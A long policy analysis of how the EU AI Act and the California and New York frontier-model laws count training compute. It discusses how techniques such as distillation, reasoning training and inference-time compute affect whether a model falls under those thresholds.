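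The definition still needs to describe the editing mechanism carefully. The MHRA said it expects an edit to be "fully predetermined", including the exact resulting sequence. Casgevy, the first gene-editing medicine to be licensed, cuts DNA at a chosen place and leaves the cell to repair it, so the resulting sequence varies slightly between cells. The proposed legal text requires only that the editing be sequence-specific, which Casgevy's is. But if the MHRA put its stricter explanation into binding guidance, the part of the new definition that covers editing could exclude Casgevy, the medicine that showed why that part was needed.

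## What AI compute thresholds count

An EU plant breeder will soon be able to tell which rules apply to a plant largely by counting its edits, and an AI developer already does much the same by counting arithmetic operations. A laboratory can find the edits in a plant's DNA, but nobody can tell from a finished model how many operations went into it, so the developer has to keep records. The developer also has to know which operations the law includes.

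### The tests in the EU, California and New York

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

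A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider, which should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider cannot argue that its safety measures have removed the risk, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. As the best models improve, a provider whose model used only slightly more than 10^25 operations should find the presumption easier to rebut.

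California's SB 53 (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A developer is covered as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

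New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same compute test and counting rule. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amendment dropped that clause, so a company can now distil a frontier model into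 a much cheaper one and stay outside both state laws, provided the new model's own training stays at or below 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, bringing the Act closer to California's.

Federal law does not appear to have displaced either state's Act. The White House issued an executive order against such laws shortly before New York's governor signed that state's Act, but such an order cannot repeal a state statute. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House proposal to suspend state AI rules for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means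 for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, though she thinks a federal standard could follow.

The earlier US Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations, has been revoked, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models. After the veto, he convened a working group to draw up a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 cites the group's principles.

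The American laws count integer operations, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. This makes little difference as long as developers train large models in floating-point arithmetic. But an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), discusses experimental models that replace most multiplications with operations on single bits. Read literally, the AI Act might not count those operations. The guidelines tell providers to count operations equally at any floating-point precision, which doesn't settle whether single-bit operations count. A drafter can avoid the problem by copying the American wording.

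### Two ways to measure training compute

The first method starts from the hardware. A developer multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and the share of that peak they achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, so language-model training usually achieves 20% to 60% of their peak speed. The guidelines give the example of an unnamed image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 operations.

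The second method starts from the model. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a typical language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is 63% of the EU threshold and about 6% of the US threshold. To cross the EU threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 24 trillion tokens.

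A regulator can check this figure with the hardware formula. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 6.3 × 10^24 operations would take 4.4 million chip-hours, or 4,000 chips running for 46 days. If a cloud company's records showed that the developer had used those chips for three months, the regulator would have good reason to ask what the rest of the time was for.

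For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the model formula should count only the parameters in use. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Counting all its parameters would give 9 × 10^25, which is 25 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

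The hardware figure includes all the work the chips did and is easier for an outsider to check, but it cannot easily separate operations that count from those that don't if both ran on the same chips. The model formula can separate them, but it relies on details that companies often keep secret. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run and keep monitoring it afterwards.

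Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission lets a provider use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore honestly report 9.3 × 10^24 for a model that used 1.2 × 10^25, and would not have to notify the Commission. This margin matters little for models far from the threshold, but it helps a developer that aims just below the threshold.

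Erben and colleagues would require both estimates, because a large gap between them could alert the regulator to undercounting, and would then average the two. Their main text recommends the geometric mean, but their annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always a little lower when the estimates differ. If the hardware gives 1.2 × 10^25 and the model formula gives 8.5 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10^24. The presumption would apply only under the geometric mean, so a statute that uses an average has to specify which one.

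### What "cumulative" includes

The formulas give the compute for one training run, but a modern model takes many runs, often with help from other models. Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, counts computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

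The guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for post-training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training data that a model produces), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges several models or builds on existing ones, it must count the compute used to train every set of parameters it combined.

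The guidelines exclude tests that don't improve the model, failed experiments, and research that helps only by teaching the staff. They also exclude compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation or an auxiliary model, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Act's wording had left this unclear. When a developer uses a second model to generate private training data, the compute used to run that model counts, but not the compute used earlier to train it.

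The guidelines exclude public data because developers who collect text from the internet often cannot tell which of it came from a model. But the exclusion also lets a developer lower its total after the work is done. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for training and 4 × 10^24 for generating data, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If it published the data, a literal reading of the guidelines would let it count only 8 × 10^24, although the model would be the same. Most companies would hesitate to give competitors such valuable data, but one that already releases its models openly might not mind.

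The California and New York statutes are less detailed. They mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so developers there have to decide whether the computing power that generates such data counts as "used" to train the model.

### When another company modifies a model

The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the main training run starts as work on the same model. Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens.

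A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model posed systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it did not. If a company passes the one-third mark when modifying a model that already posed systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the new model does too.

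The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed compute threshold would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to reach a third in 2025 and called the rule forward-looking.

The rule leaves a gap just below the EU's main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is over the threshold, but the first company's share is below it, and the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it would not normally count as a provider. Neither has to notify the Commission, though a single company that did the same training would. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could treat the second company as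 a provider if its changes made the model significantly more capable.

The American laws have no such fraction. Because their totals include the original training run, a small firm that lightly fine-tuned an openly available frontier model would arguably have a frontier model of its own. The definition of a developer seems to protect the firm, since it covers only someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power. A drafter who wants to exempt such firms should do so explicitly.

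### The Joint Research Centre study's counting rule

Erben and colleagues propose counting computation by default. For any technique, the developer would check whether the computation directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. If it does either, it counts.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question matters. To choose each move during training, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search through possible continuations. Training on the move then took only about 10^11. A rule that counted only updates to the parameters would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The study would count the search because its results were tailored to the program at that moment and would have been little use for training another.

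For the same reason, the study excludes synthetic data that could train any model, although it acknowledges that Recital 111 supports including it. The Commission followed the recital. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model itself, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
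| Generating reusable synthetic data | Counted unless the data are public | Not counted |
| Training a parent model used for distillation | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training a reward model | Not counted | Counted only if the two models train each other |
| Joining trained models into a mixture of experts | All of them counted | Only the largest counted, by default |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted |

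When developers combine several models, the study's rule is less inclusive than it sounds. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 operations each and combines them into a mixture of experts. The Commission would count 9 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold, while the study's rule gives 9 × 10^24, which is below it. Erben and colleagues saw that developers could hide computation this way, but they had no evidence that any were doing so and preferred the simpler rule.

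Under their proposal, developers could also leave techniques out of detailed tracking if these together used less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asked about them. This would reduce paperwork, but it could also exempt the stage that a regulator would most want to examine. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, largely to improve the model's reasoning.

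The study warns that any definition of cumulative compute will encourage developers to adopt designs that comply on paper but defeat its purpose, so the definition will probably need frequent reassessment. The examples of published data and combined models support this warning, because in both cases the developer can lower its compute total without weakening the model. Broad wording, such as the Commission's general rule, gives a regulator some room to respond. A closed list of techniques would be more predictable, but it would show developers more clearly what they could leave out of the count.

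### How many models cross each line

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so nobody outside the companies can count exactly how many models were trained with more than 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from what developers do disclose. *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* reports that the group had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025. The number will have grown considerably since then.

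If recent growth in compute has continued, roughly a few dozen models would be above the American threshold of 10^26 at the end of 2026. According to Erben and colleagues, the compute used for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so the estimate assumes that about as many models would be above 10^26 by then as were above 10^25 in mid-2025. A slowdown in the largest training runs would make this estimate too high.

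Forecasts of how many models will exceed the EU's threshold have been too uncertain to help a regulator decide how many staff to hire. The Joint Research Centre study's projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. The study suggested that the threshold would cover too many older models and that compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

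A model can exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the EU's threshold. It would have needed more than two and a half times that much compute to count as a frontier model in California.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve closer attention. Tests of those models should then determine what precautions they need. For this purpose, the metric must be available early, hard to dispute and rarely wrong about the most capable models, but it doesn't have to measure danger accurately. No other metric currently does as well as compute on all three requirements.

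The EU's system only partly fits this description. A notification leads to evaluations, as the argument requires, but the full set of duties applies immediately, even to a provider contesting the presumption. A threshold's errors do more harm when it triggers more duties automatically. California's lighter duties are easier to justify with a crude number, at least for developers below the revenue line.

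The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She writes that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds depend on predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale, which nobody can do. She also points to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones. Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) outperformed Falcon 180B (180 billion), which was released only the year before.

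The example is a weaker argument against counting compute than it looks. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters, but Llama was trained on over four times as much data. By the 6 × P × D formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23, a gap of only about five-fold. That gap is still serious, because a threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

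Her point about prediction is harder to answer, because even Erben and colleagues, who favour thresholds, accept that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than it predicts any single ability. Danger often comes from a single ability, such as skill at finding security flaws. They also describe a form of post-training that raised the average score of Tülu 405B, an open model, from 58.2 to 61.2 using about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one for every 80,000 already used to train it. An increase that small would not register on a threshold at the scale of 10^25 operations.

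Supporters can reply that both objections apply mainly to using a fixed number to track a fixed level of ability. At any given time, the developers with the most compute still tend to have the most capable models, partly because they put the compute they save through better methods into larger training runs. A threshold can therefore identify the current leading models if someone keeps it up to date.

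That reply is good enough for a law meant to give regulators early warning of new abilities, but it doesn't help much if the law is meant to control a particular danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after better models appear, and by then many more developers may be able to afford one like it. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, whose findings say that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and might need further legislation.

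## How developers reach the same capability with less counted compute

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, so a model that only a few companies can afford today later becomes affordable to many others. Developers reduce the compute partly through better algorithms and partly by reusing existing models. They also improve a trained model's results by training it further or letting it work longer on each question. These methods affect the counted compute differently, because some of the computation still happens where a regulator can count it and some never happens at all.

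### Better training methods

An algorithmic improvement can be a new model design or just a better balance between model size and training text. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time. The Transformer, the design that replaced them, processes a whole passage at once and learns which words are relevant to each other. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more text, and it performed better for the same compute.

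Researchers estimate the yearly gain by fixing a level of performance and working out how much compute models of successive years needed to reach it. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their finding that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. At the central rate, matching a model that took 10^25 operations would take 3.7 × 10^24 a year later.

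More recent estimates have not narrowed the range much. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a yearly reduction of 2- to 6-fold. Whitfill and colleagues put it at about 3.6-fold in 2025, but Tadepalli reports that their interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold. Tadepalli's own figure for 2026 is 2.5-fold, based on pooled estimates for training and running models.

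*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a more direct approach by placing models on a single capability scale and looking for those that match an earlier model with less compute. The method is unreliable over short periods. If a model uses a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier, extrapolating to a year gives an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

The same paper's second comparison, which is more useful to a drafter, shows that capability rose by about 0.4 units a year among models with nearly equal training compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work, gives a rise of about 0.6 units a year for the best models overall, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If those rates hold near the legal thresholds, models just below a fixed compute threshold improve about two-thirds as fast as the leading models, without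 using more compute.

Researchers disagree about whether algorithmic gains are the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested particular improvements by retraining older designs with and without them. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed to match a Transformer trained with only 10^15 operations by a factor of about 7.9. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold saving over a decade. Most of the difference comes from scale, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as models get larger. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale), and the Chinchilla correction accounts for most of the rest. According to Tadepalli, only about 2.6-fold of the gain from 2012 to 2023 would have helped equally at any scale.

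If that is right, algorithms have saved the most compute on very large training runs, which are the ones thresholds target, and the yearly average comes mostly from two large steps, so it is a poor guide to the next year's progress. But the researchers had to extrapolate from small experiments to the largest scales, and the *Rosetta Stone* data cover too narrow a range of compute to test the idea.

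Some people think developers who are catching up save far more. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the compute needed to match a known capability may fall as much as 60-fold a year. One commenter found a 16- to 26-fold fall plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but thought that figure overstated algorithmic progress. Such figures probably include some savings from distillation, because latecomers can train on a leader's outputs.

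Neither the AI Act nor the American laws adjust a model's compute count when its developer uses a better algorithm, and no counting rule could, because the developer never performs the operations the algorithm saves.

### Why prices fall faster than training compute

The best-known figure for AI's falling cost measures the price of reaching a given benchmark score, not the compute that legal thresholds count. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that this price falls 13-fold a year. In the full report, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates the fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's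 GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

The cost of using a model can fall for reasons unrelated to training compute, such as cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. Tadepalli cites an analysis of openly available models in which hardware accounts for about a 1.3-fold fall in cost each year and algorithms for about a 3-fold fall.

Developers can lower the price of using a model by using more compute to train it. Suppose a developer replaces a model of 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, with one of 7 billion parameters, trained on 150 trillion. By the 6 × P × D formula, training either model takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, but the smaller one costs about a tenth as much to run. It would probably be less capable, so the developer would have to train it for longer still to match the larger model. An estimate that Tadepalli cites suggests that cutting the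 cost of use tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. A regulator who saw only the lower price would wrongly conclude that such a model had become easier to train.

The measured fall in price also depends heavily on the method, and none of the following rates is suitable for lowering a compute threshold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used more than 21,000 posted prices to build an index, and found that the price of the same model fell by about 10% a year and the price adjusted for quality by about 52%. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used so many more tokens. Roodman and Bye track the lowest price for reaching a given score, which falls faster than the price a typical buyer pays.

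### Distillation and other reuse

In distillation, developers often train a new "student" model on the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the correct token alone. Two related techniques come from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained model guides the training of a new one, which may surpass it. In reincarnation, developers use earlier trained models to speed up the training of a new one.

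Pistillo and Villalobos estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that reusing existing models can cut training compute by up to about ten times. A kickstarted model matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnated models needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier model, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it. Orca, a language model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.

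The evidence for a tenfold saving is weaker than the list suggests. As Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, most of it comes from experiments designed for other purposes. Some of the figures compare a student model's compute with its teacher's, although the student may be less capable. DistilBERT, an early example, took 3% as much compute to train as its teacher, BERT, but kept only 97% of BERT's capabilities. Setting a threshold requires comparing a distilled model with an equally capable one trained from scratch. In one set of language-model experiments, that comparison showed a saving of 60%, or 2.5-fold.

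A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind divides the compute used in distillation into three parts: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs that the student imitates. The Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teacher, and neither do the American laws now that New York has dropped its clause on distillation.

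Meta trained the mid-sized Llama 4 Maverick using outputs from a larger teacher model, Behemoth. By the 6 × P × D formula and Meta's published figures, Behemoth would take about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and Maverick took about 2.2 × 10^24. Running Behemoth separately over all of Maverick's 22 trillion training tokens would have taken another 1.3 × 10^25, which alone exceeds the EU's threshold. Meta avoided most of that extra compute by producing the outputs while it trained Behemoth. A regulator would then have to decide whether producing them was part of Behemoth's training, which doesn't count toward Maverick's total, or generation of training data, which does.

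Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a law could cover a student model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Alternatively, they propose dividing the threshold by ten for reused models, which would lower it to 10^24 operations in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

The first remedy closes the gap for a teacher model that stays inside the company, but it would also cover a tiny student model that runs on a phone and can do very little. The second treats the largest plausible saving as normal, so a developer who saved only 2.5-fold would face a threshold ten times lower. One who saved 50-fold could still fall below it. They thought regulators could cope because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 operations by the end of 2024, but that count is now two years old.

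### Expanding an existing model

A developer can also add untrained parameters to a trained model and continue training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%.

The top of that range comes from an image model. The same method saved 60% on a small GPT model and 39% on BERT-Base. Another method saved 45% on BERT-Base and 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. These models are all tiny by current standards, so the experiments are weak evidence of what the methods would save in training runs near 10^25 operations.

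The AI Act's word "cumulative" probably covers both the original training and the expansion, but the Act does not adjust for the compute the developer saved. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^24 for expanded models in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 if lawmakers want to allow for the largest saving.

The first pair corresponds to a saving of 50%. For a saving of 20%, the equivalent EU threshold would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A law could let developers prove their actual saving, but they would have to estimate how much compute a model they never trained would have needed.

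### Fine-tuning and reasoning training

When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the main training run made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. The rest went mostly to fine-tuning, which adjusted how the model behaved and usually added little general ability. Reasoning training changed this. The developer gives the model problems, often with checkable answers, and reinforces successful attempts. The model learns to work through a problem in many steps, using knowledge from the main run.

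OpenAI's o1 shows how much a small amount of reasoning training can add. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1, at its high setting, scored 77%. On hard competition mathematics, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's main run, and that spending the same compute on extending that run would have made almost no difference. The estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which the company has not confirmed. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered, rather than from the training.

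DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That training used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's main training run.

Both the EU and the American laws count this compute, but they give each operation the same weight. Lawmakers could give reasoning training extra weight, but they would have to specify how much more it contributes. Epoch AI says researchers understand this poorly, and that the answer may depend on the strength of the base model and the reward model.

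The problem may shrink as developers use more compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for the main training run was growing four- to fivefold a year. One more tenfold increase would have taken reasoning training from a tenth of the main run's compute to the same amount. At that size, an ordinary total of training compute would reflect it. But if reasoning training still adds far more capability per operation than the main run at that scale, a model well below the threshold could have abilities that lawmakers expected only above it.

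Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They start from the Chinchilla results, in which a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Measurements of that error vary by about 1%, so they look for a fall of 2%, which is large enough to be statistically reliable. That fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute, an increase of 14.4% that they round up to 15%. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute, so the rule would spare the many small developers who adapt open models.

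The rule would not work well for reasoning training. It is based on the assumption that an operation used for fine-tuning adds about as much capability as one used for the main run, and o1 suggests otherwise. On Epoch AI's estimate, the rule would count the training that produced R1-Zero but not the training that turned GPT-4o into o1. The exemption makes more sense for a small firm that modifies someone else's model than for the company that trained it.

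### Computation at the time of use

Inference compute can raise a model's performance without changing its parameters. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose among them by majority vote or with a separate checker. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of inference compute, then plateaus. Before the plateau, going from 10 attempts to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

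Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than normal can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In most fields, the gains level off after that. But in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He treats each tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The two estimates are not independent, since both rely on a 2023 analysis that Villalobos co-wrote.

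Using more compute per question, instead of more in training, works best where somebody can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to think. But if every question takes 100 times more compute, the same chips can answer only a hundredth as many. A company would rarely accept that for all its customers just to stay below a threshold, though somebody with a few very valuable problems might pay for it. Tools also add ability without adding to the training compute count. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model a much better programmer by giving it access to files and other software.

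### Ord's distinction

Ord separates inference during deployment, when customers use the model, from inference during training, when the developer uses a model's outputs to improve the next one. Inference during training can build the benefits of long thinking into the next model.

Ord's main example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Its developer repeatedly trained it to predict the result of its own search without searching, which made both the search and the program's first guesses stronger. The final version was rated 5,185 points with search and, without it, 3,055 points, about the level of a human professional. Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, but he is unsure how far the process could go before it levelled off.

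Inference during training fits reasonably well into existing law, because the Commission's guidelines count reinforcement learning and the generation of private training data. Ord worries that a company could avoid oversight by not releasing such a model, since he reads the EU's threshold as requiring oversight only on deployment. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites Pistillo's different reading, that the Act covers AI systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions.

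The law has no rule for counting compute used for inference during deployment. Ansari found that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the emerging British approach do not address it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the EU's wording on cumulative training compute would have to stretch "quite far" to cover what makes reasoning models capable. The guidelines published later that year addressed that concern as it applied to training.

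Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any unusually high inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 to answer a request but now uses 10^15. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and treat it as equivalent to a 100-fold increase in training compute, which brings the total to 10^26 operations.

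The proposed baseline of 10^11 operations per request is a bigger problem, because a model trained with 10^24 operations needs roughly that many to produce one token. By the Chinchilla proportions, such a model has about 90 billion parameters and uses about 1.8 × 10^11 operations per token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^14 operations, so the rule, read literally, would count it as more than a thousand times the baseline. A workable rule would have to define a normal answer, and the definition would go out of date as models wrote longer ones.

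Ord objects in principle to thresholds that include deployment, because they would make a model's status depend on how somebody uses it, whereas a training threshold identifies dangerous objects. The same model could be covered for one customer and not for another, and the developer of an open model could not know in advance whether it would be covered.

He tentatively suggests a second tier instead. The law would cover every model above 10^26 operations, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that its developer had trained to make good use of long inference. The test would still apply to the model and its developer. But the leading companies had already adopted reasoning models by 2025, so the second tier might soon cover all general-purpose models above 10^24.

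### Capable models below the thresholds

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, at the end of 2024 about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's line of 10^25 operations, and none, not even the best, was known to exceed the American line of 10^26. Phi-4 and R1, which are estimated to fall below the EU's line, are more informative examples. The estimates in the table apply the 6 × P × D formula to figures that the developers published.

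| Model | Estimated training compute | How close to the frontier | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's phi-4, December 2024 | 8 × 10^23 to 10^24 | Beat GPT-4o, which generated some of its training data, on graduate-level science and competition mathematics | Strong on these tests, less so across the board |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | Comparable to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, by DeepSeek's own tests | Compute for reinforcement learning and training data |
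| OpenAI's deep research, February 2025 | Below 10^26 | May exceed a model given 10^26 operations of ordinary training, in Ord's view | An informed guess about both compute and performance |

R1 is the strongest case. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Adding a fifth for reinforcement learning, the share that Epoch AI gives for R1-Zero, brings the total to about 4 × 10^24. R1 would reach the EU's threshold only if this estimate were too low by a factor of 2.5. But R1 matched o1 on a particular group of tasks, the ones that reasoning training helps most.

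For models released in 2026, public evidence is better about size and price than about training compute. GPT-5.6 Luna is cheap to run, but it may have taken a great deal of compute to train, as in the example of the smaller, longer-trained model.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Such a card can hold a compressed model of roughly 30 billion parameters. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer would have to train a model of that size on about 56 trillion tokens, nearly four times the 15 trillion that Caputo gives for leading models in early 2025. Many of these small models were therefore probably below the threshold, unless distillation or reinforcement learning added a lot of compute.

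### Do the leaders stay above the line?

Defenders of compute thresholds expect the leading companies to put the compute they save into larger training runs, because these companies are competing to have the best model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls growth in compute "the key to AI progress", though it acknowledges that algorithms and data matter too. Even the essay co-written by Google DeepMind staff, which is mostly about the weaknesses of compute counts, predicts that frontier capabilities will keep appearing among the models that use the most compute.

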